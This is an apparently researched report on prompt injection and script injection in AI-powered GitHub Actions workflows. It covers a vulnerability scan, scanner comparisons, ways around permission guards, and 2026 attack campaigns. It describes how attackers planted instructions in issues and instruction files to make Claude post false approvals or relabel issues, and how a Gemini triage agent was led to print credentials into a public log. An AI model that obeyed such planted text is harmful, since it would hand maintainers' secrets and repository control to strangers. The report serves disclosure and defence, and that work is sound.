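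The version number doesn't show when they did so, either. *A Comprehensive Framework for Automated Segmentation of Perivascular Spaces in Brain MRI* (2024), a study of the fluid-filled spaces around the brain's blood vessels, was already using nnU-Net 2.4.2 in November 2024. Version 2.4.1 must therefore have come out at least 18 months before the CVE entry. It must also have come out before Anthropic released its action in 2025, so it can't have included a fix for a workflow that used that action. Perhaps somebody entered a number only because CVE entries have a field for affected versions.

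Other databases repeated the number. OSV's *CVE-2026-44246* (2026) marks 13 releases as affected, from 1.1.2 to 2.4. OpenCVE published an AI-written analysis that warns, "Users who have not upgraded to 2.4.1 or later are at risk," but the same page says no vendor fix is available. The analysis does make one useful suggestion, to check the workflow file itself.

A false alarm of this kind can disrupt research. Scientists often keep the same software versions throughout a study so that others can reproduce the results. The study of perivascular spaces, for example, reports the exact versions of nnU-Net, Python and two other components. If a hospital's security scanner uses one of these databases, it could flag an older nnU-Net as a high-severity risk, and the researchers might have to upgrade halfway through a study or spend time explaining why they shouldn't.

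People who might need to act would get no useful warning. Anyone who copied the workflow into another repository has to fix that copy by hand. GitHub users had also forked nnU-Net 2,037 times by June 2025, and any fork made while the vulnerable workflow was there would include it. Forks are probably low-risk, because they don't inherit the original project's secrets, so Claude couldn't run until the fork's owner supplied a model key.

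Wang and colleagues list the nnU-Net workflow as fixed, but the catalogue entry doesn't describe what changed. For triage, they generally advise giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a tightly limited command. As with Cline, most of the protection would come from limiting the agent's commands.

### xtuner and the community projects

Another academic-style project on the list is xtuner, the Chinese research project InternLM's toolkit for training language models. Its workflow `claude-general.yml` passed comment text to Claude, a weakness that was assigned CVE-2026-42848 and that the maintainers have fixed. Anthropic's action blocks outsiders by default, so the workflow presumably relaxed that check, as nnU-Net's did. The file's name suggests an all-purpose assistant, which would normally need more tools than a triage agent, but Wang and colleagues don't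 give a severity score or describe what Claude could do in this workflow.

Several volunteer and community projects had the same general fault as GitHub's `summary.yml`, a later step that trusted the model's answer, but the file names suggest that they had built workflows for other jobs:

| Project | What it makes | Apparent job of the workflow | Maintainers' response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP MASTG | A guide to testing the security of mobile apps | Moderating issues and pull requests | Fixed |
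| Meshtastic | Software for long-range radio devices | Triage of issues and of pull requests (two workflows) | Accepted the reports |
| Commons Android app | An app for adding photos to Wikimedia Commons | Spotting unrelated changes in pull requests | Fixed |
| lazyjournal | A viewer for system logs | Analysing issues and checking pull requests (two workflows) | Fixed |
| OmniBlocks | A version of the Scratch programming editor | Catching spam comments, and one unclear job (two workflows) | Fixed |

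OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes some of the best-known guidance on software security, and xtuner's developers work on language models professionally. Their expertise evidently didn't prevent these mistakes, probably because maintainers see workflows as routine maintenance and review them less carefully than the software they publish.

### A same-day fix and a four-month wait

In August 2025, GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's team for finding vulnerabilities in open source software, used a code scanner and an AI agent to look for insecure workflows. It reported problems to two projects within two days of each other, and one project took much longer than the other to fix them.

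The ACL Anthology is an online archive of research papers on computational linguistics. Two of its workflows pasted the title of a pull request into a script, and one of them pasted the description too. Both used the `pull_request_target` trigger, so commands a stranger put in that text could have run with permission to change the repository. This was ordinary script injection, and neither workflow used an AI model. The maintainers heard about it on 13 August and fixed both files that day.

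PraisonAI is a framework for building AI agents. GitHub Security Lab reports that it emailed the project on 11 August about a flaw in the workflow that ran Claude for issue triage. The fix came on 16 December, 127 days later.

A script in PraisonAI's Claude workflow pasted the issue's title and body into its own code, the same fault as in the ACL Anthology. Commands that a stranger hid in an issue could therefore have run, with access to the project's Anthropic API key, no matter how well Claude resisted prompt injection.

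The fault was also hard to find from the workflow file, which called an issue-triage action in PraisonAI's own repository. That action called a second one, which contained the faulty lines. The project had named the second action `claude-code-action`, like Anthropic's product. A maintainer could easily have assumed that Anthropic looked after it, but it was PraisonAI's own file and would not have received Anthropic's fixes.

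Both projects needed the usual fix for script injection, a change to a few lines, so the difficulty of the repair can't explain the difference in response time. Two cases are also too few to show that academic archives respond faster than software projects. GitHub Security Lab's timeline doesn't record when anyone at PraisonAI read the email, so the maintainers may have ignored it for months, or they may have seen it in December and acted at once. Either way, the workflow remained open to attack by strangers the whole time.

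### Finding someone to tell

Sometimes a researcher has to ask for a security contact before reporting a vulnerability. GitHub Security Lab had to do this when it found script injection in the release workflow of cross-platform-actions, an action that other projects use in their own workflows. It asked for a contact on 20 August, and the advisory was published on 27 October (GitHub Security Lab, 2025).

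A security policy, a short file that explains how to report a vulnerability privately, avoids this delay. In June 2025, ecosyste.ms listed only a readme and a licence among nnU-Net's standard project files, so the project probably had no security policy then. By May 2026, it had published its own advisory through GitHub, which suggests that it had found a way to handle reports. But of the 187 cases that Wang and colleagues chose to report first, 102 were in repositories with no private channel, and the researchers had to ask those maintainers to create one before sharing any details.

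That figure covers open source projects of every kind, so it doesn't show whether research software is worse than the rest. It might be, because research groups often rely on doctoral students and people on short contracts, and the person who set up a triage agent may have left by the time somebody reports a flaw in it. The model key might then belong to a former colleague's account, and perhaps nobody still in the group knows why the workflow has its permissions.

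nnU-Net is probably not typical in this respect. Fabian Isensee, the first author of the 2021 paper that introduced it, is also named as lead developer on Helmholtz's page, and the project has two established research groups behind it. A package written for one thesis has neither advantage. If its author has moved on, a report may reach an abandoned university email address while the workflow keeps answering new issues.

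## A scan of 13,392 AI workflows

Wang and colleagues found the weaknesses in nnU-Net, xtuner and the community projects through a deliberate search. The researchers work at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, the Chinese security company 360 and Macquarie University in Australia. Their May 2026 study is the best available evidence of how common such weaknesses are beyond the well-known cases.

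The researchers first collected AI-assisted actions from GitHub's marketplace. Its category for them had 1,027 entries, and keyword searches added eight more, including OpenAI's. Two of the 1,035 had no usable description file, which left 1,033. The researchers then searched public repositories, excluding forks, for workflow files that call these actions. GitHub's code search cuts off long lists of results, so they split the biggest searches by file size. They found 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories.

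The sample is large but doesn't include every public AI workflow. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a review of the most popular AI actions by the cloud security company Wiz, counts more than 12,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's action and more than 1,000 that use Google's. Wang and colleagues found 5,212 and 244. The two counts may come from different months, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Wang and colleagues' search missed many files. If so, the study's totals are too low, though its rates could still be about right.

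### How the tool follows a stranger's text

The researchers built a tool called TaintAWI. It uses taint analysis, an established technique that marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through a program. For each workflow, the tool maps the jobs, steps, variables and outputs, with an arrow wherever a value can pass from one to another.

OpenAI's workflow for labelling Codex issues, which anyone could start, is their main example:

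1. The tool marks the issue's title and body as untrusted, because a stranger can write them.
2. The workflow puts both into the model's prompt.
3. The model's reply leaves the action as an output, and one job hands it to the next.
4. A script reads the labels from the reply and applies them to the issue.

Older scanners stop tracking a stranger's text when it reaches the model, because no line of code copies that text into the reply. TaintAWI treats the whole reply as possibly influenced by any stranger whose text is in the prompt. This rule is crude, but without it the tool found only 103 of the 496 weaknesses that the researchers eventually confirmed.

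Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns. In "Prompt-to-Agent", a stranger's text may steer how a model uses its tools. nnU-Net's triage workflow had this weakness. In "Prompt-to-Script", the text influences the model's answer, which an ordinary script then acts on, as in GitHub's template for summarising new issues. OpenAI's labelling workflow had both patterns.

Finally, the tool checks for a guard that would keep a stranger from starting the model, either in the action's settings or in a condition the maintainer wrote into the workflow. If it finds one, it drops the case. A setting that admits everyone does not count as a guard.

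The untrusted sources the researchers list are details of the event that started the workflow, such as an issue's body or a branch name. Some workflows instead tell an agent to read the newest issue, and the agent fetches the text itself. The tool would probably find no untrusted input to trace in these workflows, although the agent reads the same text. Wang and colleagues recommend a tightly limited version of this arrangement, but a project that adopted it without the limits could drop out of the count without being any safer.

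### From 881 risky paths to 496 weaknesses

| Result | Workflows | Share of all workflows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger's text had a risky path | 881 | 6.6% |
| A guard blocked the path | 362 | 2.7% |
| The tool reported a weakness | 519 | 3.9% |
| The researchers confirmed it by hand | 496 | 3.7% |

About one workflow in 27 had a confirmed weakness. These 496 workflows were in 440 repositories, or 4.1% of the repositories in the study.

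In 429 of the 496 cases, a stranger could have attacked the workflow through text in an issue's title or body. In 50, they could have used a pull request's title or description. A few workflows could have been attacked through more than one route.

A stranger could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, through 391 of the workflows. Through 307, they could reach a shell command or another tool, through 81 they could write files, and through four they could send data over the network. These groups overlap. Wang and colleagues don't grade the cases by severity, so a workflow that could at worst mislabel an issue counts the same as one that would let a stranger run commands on the machine.

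### Half the plain model calls, almost none of Claude's

GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which sends text to a model and returns the answer, accounted for 393 of the 496 weaknesses, or 79%. It gives the model no shell and no way to edit files, so in all 393 cases the danger came from a script that used the answer without checking it. The other 103 cases involved an agent that a stranger might steer, and 26 of those also had a script that used the agent's output without checking it.

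Copies of GitHub's summary template explain only part of this. The tool found 93 copies of the old version, so at least 300 of the 393 were not copies of it. Some may be based on the unsafe examples that GitHub published for maintainers in August 2025, but Wang and colleagues don't trace where the files came from.

The differences between actions are clearer when set against how many workflows use each one:

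| Action | Workflows in the study | Confirmed weaknesses | Rate | Built-in guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google's `run-gemini-cli` | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Anthropic's `claude-code-base-action` | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| OpenAI's `codex-action` | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic's `claude-code-action` | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The two actions with a guard have the lowest rates, but the guard can't fully explain the difference. People often use `ai-inference` to process new issues from strangers, whereas many Claude workflows run only when a maintainer requests something and never include a stranger's text in a prompt. Comparing Anthropic's two components is somewhat fairer because both run the same kind of agent. The one without a permission check had a rate about 35 times as high as the other, though their users probably differ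 too, which may explain some of the gap.

The 362 protected workflows show the same pattern. Of these, 335 had a guard built into the action, 56 had one that the project had written, and 29 had both. Maintainers have to know that a guard is missing before they can write one, but a guard that is on by default protects them even if they have never heard of it.

Only 21 of the 1,033 actions offered a guard. That is a poor record for action developers, but it makes the average project look worse off than it is, because nearly a third of the 1,033 turned out not to use a language model, and the two guarded actions in the table appear in roughly 43% of the workflows.

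Most of the 393 workflows have presumably stopped working since GitHub closed its model service in July 2026, unless their owners connected them to another one. The 103 cases with agents did not depend on that service.

### Problems with the guards themselves

Wiz found several ways around the permission checks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions, all of which depend on a maintainer having let some bots through.

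Both actions recognised a bot by its name and did not check whether the project had installed it. RyotaK had reported this flaw in Anthropic's action in January, and Wiz also found it in OpenAI's. Allowing a single bot by name was safer than allowing all bots only if nobody else could register that name.

A more common setting admits Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing dependency updates. Wiz showed that an outsider could trigger a run and make GitHub record Dependabot as the account behind it. In Wiz's test, Anthropic's action rejected the outsider's pull request, then accepted the same one under Dependabot's name. OpenAI responded by removing Dependabot from its trusted accounts and adding a setting for naming individual bots. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that the bots a maintainer admits don't need write access.

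Wang and colleagues' tool doesn't treat a list as a guard if it admits everyone, but it would presumably accept a list with one bot on it. Some of the 335 workflows it classed as protected may therefore have been open to an attacker who knew these tricks.

Wiz's other main finding concerns credentials that are hard to recognize. Some actions log a workflow in to a cloud service and leave the login details in a file on the machine. Wiz tested an issue-triage workflow that used Gemini through Google Cloud in this way. The model refused part of the injected request but still printed the file's contents in the run's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

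Claude was better at recognising such a file as sensitive, but it had to read the file first. With the action's detailed logging on, the contents were logged before Claude could decline to repeat them. Wiz advises against detailed logging in public repositories, and against putting a cloud login and an AI action in the same workflow. Research groups that pay for a model with university cloud credit are among those more likely to have both in one workflow.

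### What "exploitable" means here

Wang and colleagues judged the 496 workflows exploitable by examining their files. They assumed an attacker with a GitHub account who can open issues, submit pull requests or comment, but can't change the workflow, the settings or the secrets. A workflow counted as exploitable if the attacker's text could reach something that matters and no guard blocked it. The researchers did not report attacking the 496 workflows, whereas Isbarov and colleagues ran theirs live.

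The tool's precision of 95.6% is the share of its 519 reports that were confirmed in this review. The tool's designers also did the review, so the figure mainly shows that the tool applies their definition correctly. It doesn't measure how often an attack would work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a repository's own policies, a missing secret or a workflow that always fails could make a real attack difficult.

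An essay on the forum LessWrong, *We cannot simulate AI security research*, goes further and argues that most reported attacks on AI workflows don't work in practice. An attacker has to get past separate defences in the workflow file, in GitHub and at the AI company, and a proof of concept often leaves some of them out. This is a serious objection to the 103 cases with agents, where a current model may well refuse the injected instructions. It is a weaker objection to the 393 cases with scripts, where a model can carry a stranger's text into the script just by summarising it faithfully.

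Many of the weaknesses could also do little harm. Of the 343 previously unreported ones, 156 were in repositories with no stars and no record of a successful workflow run. The 440 repositories have 421,098 stars combined, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence that the problem affects actively used projects and not just toy examples, but OpenAI's Codex alone accounts for 75,373 of those stars. The sample evidently contains some very popular projects and many abandoned experiments.

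The count is probably too low in other ways. The researchers checked 400 of the roughly 5,800 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real weaknesses. At that rate, TaintAWI would have missed up to 190 cases in total, though probably fewer, because different scanners often flag the same file.

The company Novee Security later found more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to those behind recent flaws in AI vendors' own workflows, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. This is close to the 103 agent cases, but the two counts may cover different things.

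The paper contains a few small errors that don't affect its main results. For example, it says that 7,258 workflows use the ten most popular actions, but the figures in its own table add up to 7,858. A bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues don't separate volunteer projects from companies' repositories, so the rate of one repository in 25 may be too high or too low for small projects.

### Trying to tell the maintainers

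Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 weaknesses, nearly a third, but the projects had not fixed them.

The researchers prioritized the 187 of the 343 new cases that were in repositories with at least one star or a successful run. They could formally report only 85 of them, because the other 102 were in repositories whose maintainers first had to open a private channel. By the time the paper appeared, the researchers had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

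If all 26 responses were to the 85 formal reports, fewer than a third of those reports got an answer. Maintainers had fixed 21 of the 26 cases and accepted three more, and OpenAI and Google had acknowledged the other two. Twelve of the 23 repositories that responded had fewer than 100 stars.

Small projects seem able to make the repair. It is usually a change of a few lines, and people with tiny projects managed it. It is harder to find someone who is reachable, reads the message and believes it. A maintainer who has spent a year deleting machine-written vulnerability reports may not trust a stranger who asks for a private channel and won't yet explain why.

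Silence can also mean that the project is abandoned or that the maintainer hadn't opened the email yet. Wang and colleagues don't give the dates of their reports, so it is unclear how long people had to reply. The low response rate is therefore weak evidence about volunteers' willingness to respond. It does show that by May 2026, private reporting, one project at a time, had led to only 24 accepted or fixed cases out of 496, about 5%.

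### What a scanner would catch

A maintainer could run a scanner instead of waiting for a researcher's email. Wang and colleagues compared their scanner with four others on the same workflows. Two of these, Prompt Injection Scanner and the Opengrep rules that Daelman announced for Aikido, look specifically for AI workflows. The other two, Argus and GitHub's CodeQL, are general tools that the researchers configured to recognize which inputs are prompts.

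| Scanner | Alerts | Confirmed weaknesses found, of 496 | Share of the 103 agent cases found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 100% |
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 76% |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 74% |
| Aikido's Opengrep rules | 1,658 | 73 | 71% |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 64% |

The comparison favors TaintAWI because the 496 weaknesses are the ones it found itself, so it could not miss any. The other four tools analyze a workflow only as far as the prompt, so they found none of the cases where only a later script was at fault. They found between two thirds and three quarters of the agent cases, which they could detect. Their main drawback for a volunteer is the number of alerts, most of which were false alarms by the study's definition.

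Scanners without AI-specific checks differ even more in what they report. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compares nine free scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. Five of them look for places where outside text could get into a script. In the same files, zizmor reported 1,778 such places, semgrep 255, poutine 107, actionlint 31 and scorecard 5.

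A scanner can report more weaknesses without being more accurate, so Fares and colleagues also examined 54 of the workflows by hand. They compared zizmor and poutine on the seven types of weakness that both cover, and the sample contained 71 examples of these. zizmor found 59% of them, but only 23% of its alerts were correct. poutine found 11%, and 57% of its alerts were correct. For this sample, zizmor would show a maintainer roughly 180 alerts, about 42 of them real, while poutine would show about 14, eight of them real.

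Fares and colleagues recommend poutine and actionlint as a basic set because they complement each other: poutine looks for security faults and raises relatively few alerts, while actionlint finds structural mistakes and features that GitHub's machines no longer support. But fewer than half of actionlint's alerts were correct. The test also used mid-2025 versions of the scanners on companies' files, and only five of the 54 workflows contained an injection fault, so it provides weak evidence for choosing a tool for a small project with an AI workflow.

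zizmor has a particular advantage for such a project. According to zizmor's *Audit Rules*, its stricter settings flag every placeholder inside a script, whether or not the value looks dangerous. The faulty line in GitHub's old summary template was exactly that, so zizmor would flag it without knowing that a model had written the answer. Wang and colleagues did not include zizmor in their comparison, so the number of the 393 script cases that it would have caught is unknown. Running it once on the stricter setting, when adding a model to a workflow, seems worth the false alarms.

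zizmor is much less helpful with agents. Its *Release Notes* for versions 1.18 to 1.29 list many new checks, but none made for AI agents. They also report that version 1.27.0 printed the user's GitHub credentials in its log, which version 1.28.0 fixed.

GitHub has since improved CodeQL, but the prompt injection check that GitHub (2026) announced in July covers JavaScript and TypeScript programs, not the workflow files that these projects need checked. In August, GitHub (2026) adjusted CodeQL's warnings about cache tampering because workflows started by certain low-trust triggers can now only read the main branch's cache. If opening an issue is one of those triggers, the route that Cline's intruder probably used no longer works.

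Some scanners with rules for AI agents check very little. The *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule* from sisaku-security describes a check for outside text placed directly in a prompt, and recommends passing the text through a variable instead. That would stop the alert, but the agent would still read the text. Gemini CLI's triage workflow was already passing outside text through variables when Aikido got it to leak test credentials.

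*Agentic Actions Auditor*, from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, follows outside text through variables into the prompt. It also reviews the agent's tools, its sandbox and the list of people who may start the agent. Wang and colleagues cite the auditor but did not test it.

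## Campaigns that searched for weak workflows automatically

Attackers also search GitHub for weak workflows. Researchers documented three campaigns in 2026 in which attackers sent hostile pull requests, issues or comments to many projects within a short time. Few of these attempts involved an AI agent on the project's side. Most relied on script injection or on workflows that run an outsider's code, so they could succeed against a project that had never used a language model.

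### An account that called itself an AI agent

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw was created on 20 February 2026. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Adnan Khan, who had found Cline's weakness, alerted other researchers to the account. Sharma (2026) then reported on it for StepSecurity on 1 March, in *hackerbot-claw*.

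By its own description, the account worked from an index of 47 types of weakness, looking for repositories that matched and then testing them. Sharma dates the scanning from 21 February. The monitoring company Datadog, one of the targets, later examined the account's activity log. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, Datadog's own account, count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. The two reports name eight of the nine:

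| Target | Aimed at an AI agent? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| awesome-go, a list of software for the Go language | No | The attacker's code ran and sent out the workflow token |
| akri, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project | No | The attacker's code ran |
| Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner | No | The attacker stole a lasting credential and took over the repository |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | No | The attacker's code ran and added a harmless branch |
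| Microsoft's `ai-discovery-agent` | No | The attacker's code probably ran |
| RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust | No | The attack started but failed on an encoding error |
| The `ambient-code` platform | Yes | Claude refused twice |
| Datadog's main monitoring agent | Yes | Claude refused twice |

Sharma gives the number of successes as four, five and six in different places. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) lists three confirmed cases (Trivy, awesome-go and akri), and Datadog confirmed its own, so the account succeeded against at least four of its nine targets. The evidence for Microsoft's repository is that a workflow step took more than two and a half minutes when it should have taken a moment. If that case is counted, *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) is correct that the account ran code in more than half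 of its targets.

This is a high success rate, but the account seems to have attacked only repositories where it had already spotted a weakness. Nobody has published how many it scanned and passed over, so the rate is weak evidence about the average project.

Two of the targets, awesome-go and RustPython, are community projects that depend largely on volunteers. At awesome-go, the attacker made six attempts in 18 hours. The first four failed for technical reasons, and the last captured a workflow token with permission to change code and merge pull requests. The attacker had only minutes to use the token before it expired, and Sharma reports no damage to the repository.

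RustPython faced a greater risk because its workflow held a personal access token, which does not expire when the job ends. On 2 March, a day after Sharma's report, the workflow evaluated the attacker's text as a command, and only a mistake in the text stopped it from doing more. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), a 1 March advisory on an open source security mailing list, had also warned of attacks in progress and rated their severity as high. Another researcher, Thierry Abaléa, independently checked the targeted workflows and found several still vulnerable.

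The log is strong evidence that one account carried out these attacks, but the evidence that an AI ran the account is weaker and comes mostly from the account's own profile. Robinson calls the campaign autonomous, while Cohen writes "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which seems closer to what outsiders can know. The account's quick, repeated attempts are consistent with an agent learning from its errors, but a person with a coding assistant could have worked at the same pace. None of these reports identifies who was behind the campaign.

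### What contained the attack at Datadog

An attacker ran code through a weak workflow in a Datadog repository. The workflow pasted the names of changed files into a script, and anyone could start it with a comment. Its token could write to the repository, and according to Datadog's audit logs, the attacker used this access to add a branch containing one harmless commit.

The attacker could not change the main branch, because Datadog requires a pull request for changes to it and does not let workflows create or approve pull requests. Other rules protected the release tags. Datadog found that no secrets had leaked, and it merged a fix about 11 hours after the first hostile pull request.

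A volunteer can set up similar rules on a single public repository, which takes some time but needs no security staff afterwards. Datadog's other advantage, a system that uses a language model to check incoming changes, is harder to copy. It flagged the pull request within seconds and passed it to an incident team. A small project might have learned of the attack only when a maintainer next looked at GitHub.

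GitHub's December block on `pull_request_target` would by default have covered the weak workflows at awesome-go, RustPython and Trivy. It would not have covered those at Datadog, akri and Microsoft's repository, which ran in response to comments.

### The theft at Trivy and what followed

Trivy scans other software for known vulnerabilities, and thousands of organisations run it automatically. On 28 February, one of its workflows, which had access to a personal access token, ran code from hackerbot-claw's pull request. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker was using the token to change the repository directly.

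According to Aqua's disclosure, which Sharma summarises, the attacker made the repository private, renamed it and put an empty one in its place. The attacker also deleted all releases from 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 and uploaded a suspicious file for Trivy's code editor extension to Open VSX. A message left in Trivy's readme claimed that the token no longer worked and presented the theft as a favour, which is hard to believe given the deleted releases.

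Aqua removed the weak workflow, restored public access and republished the newest version. It also replaced its credentials, but Aqua Security (2026) later acknowledged that some old ones had remained valid and that an attacker had used them on 19 March to publish malicious software under Trivy's name.

This second attack reached Trivy's users. The attacker published a malicious version 0.69.4 and altered two actions that other projects use to install and run the scanner. According to the vulnerability entry reproduced by Mondoo, 76 of the main action's 77 version labels and all seven of the second action's led to software that steals credentials. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* warns anyone who downloaded the affected Trivy images from its registry between 19 and 23 March. A maintainer with no weak workflows could still have lost secrets by running the scanner. Pinning the action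 to an exact earlier version rather than a label would generally have avoided this, because the attacker had moved the labels.

Accounts differ on how the access persisted. According to Mondoo's entry, Aqua did not revoke all its credentials at the same time, so an attacker with one valid token could have collected the new credentials over several days. Akamai writes that a group called TeamPCP reportedly used the token stolen three weeks earlier. Either way, Aqua had declared the problem solved too soon, as Cline had a few weeks before.

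It is also unclear whether hackerbot-claw and TeamPCP were the same people. Aqua treats the two attacks as one operation in its timeline, and the second depended on access gained in the first. But the first attacker advertised the theft in the readme, while the second hid malicious code in software that people already trusted. TeamPCP could have run the hackerbot-claw account, or obtained the credentials from whoever did.

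The damage spread well beyond Trivy. Trend Micro counts at least seven waves in TeamPCP's campaign, including the April attack on elementary-data. Another wave hit a scanner made by Checkmarx and led to the compromise of the password manager Bitwarden's command-line program through stolen npm tokens.

### Four attempts to manipulate Claude

Hackerbot-claw tried to manipulate an AI agent in four of its attempts, and Claude refused each time. Two of these attempts targeted the `ambient-code` platform, where Claude reviewed pull requests. The attacker replaced the contents of the project's instruction file for Claude with instructions to alter the readme and post a false approval. The second attempt presented similar instructions as the project's normal review policy.

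The workflow's settings made the attempts possible. It used `pull_request_target`, loaded the contributor's version of the instruction file and gave its token permission to change code. Its `allowed_non_write_users` setting also let anyone trigger it. The action logged a warning about that setting but still ran.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected both attempts and warned the maintainers not to merge the pull requests. Sharma could follow its reasoning because the action published a summary of each run, a feature RyotaK had identified as a possible source of leaks.

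The workflow also limited Claude to viewing pull requests and issues and posting comments, so it could not have saved a change to the readme even if the attacker had persuaded it. Claude could still have posted the false approval, and only its refusal prevented that.

In the other two attempts, the attacker opened issues aimed at Datadog's triage workflow, which ran on Anthropic's action. One was meant to make Claude label every open issue, and the other to make it change the file that assigns code reviewers. The attacker had evidently read the workflow's public instructions, because one issue included a command to ignore specific parts of them. Claude ignored the attacker's instructions and did the triage. Datadog checked what a successful attack could have reached and found no sensitive secrets.

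Datadog's branch rules kept the attacker away from the main branch after the attack that did not involve a model had succeeded. Sharma overlooks this in concluding that Claude's detection was the only defence that worked.

Four refusals are encouraging, but they are too few to give a failure rate. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimates for an attacker who may keep trying:

| Model | Attempts allowed | Chance that at least one works |
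| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 58.4% |

The figures come from Anthropic's tests, not from GitHub workflows, and newer models have since replaced the models tested. But the smallest and cheapest model did by far the worst, and a project that pays for its own triage has a reason to choose it.

### Hundreds of pull requests, mostly to small projects

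The second campaign, prt-scan, was much larger and less selective. Security researcher Charlie Eriksen made it public on 2 April 2026, when he described an account that was opening hundreds of hostile pull requests. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces the campaign back to 11 March, three weeks earlier.

The attacker first opened ten pull requests to small repositories, then 47 from a second account, some of them to larger projects. After a two-week gap, the attacker resumed in late March. The last of the six accounts then opened more than 475 pull requests in 26 hours on 2 and 3 April. SafeDep's *prt-scan* counted at least 256 from this account, with projects from Amazon's cloud business and the security company Palo Alto Networks among the targets.

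All of the campaigns looked for workflows that used `pull_request_target` and ran the contributor's code. When a workflow ran the attacker's code, that code tried to collect the workflow's credentials. Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded, or at most a few dozen. Most of the successes were at small hobby projects and exposed only the temporary workflow token.

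Some attacks did more harm. Wiz confirmed that the attacker stole credentials for Amazon's cloud, Cloudflare and the web host Netlify. The attacker also compromised 106 versions of two npm packages that share a maintainer. Judging by their version numbers, these were test builds of pull requests, which few people would install by accident.

Larger targets, including Sentry, OpenSearch and NixOS, blocked the attack. Wiz credits three kinds of protection:

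- a maintainer had to approve runs for first-time contributors
- the workflow accepted only certain people
- the workflow ran only when particular files changed

Small projects can use these settings too. NixOS and the charting library recharts, which also withstood attack, rely heavily on volunteers, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain why hobby projects fared worse. Maintainers have to know that a setting exists before they can use it, and someone who maintains a package alone at weekends may never have had a reason to look.

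There is good evidence that one actor controlled all six accounts. The accounts used the same pull request title and text, similar branch names, and variations on two email addresses. A copycat is unlikely because much of the activity happened before the campaign became public. Wiz doesn't name the person or group responsible.

Wiz infers the use of AI from the pace of the pull requests and from code adapted to each project's programming language. The pace is weak evidence because an ordinary script can open pull requests faster than that, and Wiz's figure of about seven an hour doesn't match its own count of 475 in 26 hours. The adapted code is better evidence, and so are mistakes such as adding a Rust build file to a Python project. Wiz concludes that the attacker had automated the work without understanding GitHub's permissions.

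That attacker still stole working credentials. When each additional attempt takes almost no effort, attackers can target even unimportant projects, and a success rate that would discourage a person working by hand can still be worthwhile.

### The posts of 1 September

On 1 September 2026, somebody sent at least 83 hostile issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of the security company Radware described the campaign on 29 October as a coordinated attack, and The Register also covered it. *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI*, a post by rulestack, gives the same figures and offers maintainers a short check for the weakness.

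Two posts, or about one in 40, produced evidence that the attacker's commands had run. Two is a minimum, since an outsider can't always see what happened inside a workflow. The campaign's timing suggests a single operator with a script, but it doesn't show who that was or whether a language model wrote the posts.

Radware classes the attack as command injection, which needs no AI agent, and the usual remedy for script injection would have stopped it.

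The campaign still matters to projects with triage agents because it used the channels those agents read. An attacker who can post to 61 repositories in under an hour could just as easily send prompt injections. Microsoft had already seen such attempts against several vendors' workflows, and one against Cline very likely led to its unauthorised release. But in the three campaigns described here, the only known attempts to attack agents are hackerbot-claw's four. Based on the published record, maintainers therefore have more reason to fix ordinary script injections first and then restrict the agent.

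### Stolen accounts that needed no weak workflow

In a larger series of attacks in October and November 2026, the attackers used stolen GitHub accounts to add their own workflows to repositories. Because these accounts already had write access, the attackers didn't need to find a mistake in the maintainers' files.

Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) reported the activity on 9 October. The count soon rose, and The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) cites Socket's figure of more than 500 accounts active since 7 October. Poireault's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026) reported on 9 November that Uber repositories were among those affected.

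The November figures are more precise. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*, researchers at Aikido found 4,837 compromised accounts that had opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories, at least 1,835 of which were affected. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that the malicious workflow ran in at least 1,806 repositories. Both figures are about 3% of the targeted repositories, so headlines about tens of thousands of compromised projects overstate the confirmed thefts. The reports use different names for the October and November activity, and it isn't established that the same people were responsible for both.

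*Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) describes the November attack as spreading through stolen tokens. To stop it, a maintainer would have had to protect the accounts and tokens with access to the repository, and notice a workflow that nobody on the project had written. Restricting an AI agent or correcting a template would not have stopped it. The October attackers also searched source code and its history for AI credentials, so they could steal a model key that a maintainer had once saved in a file by mistake, even if no agent ever ran.

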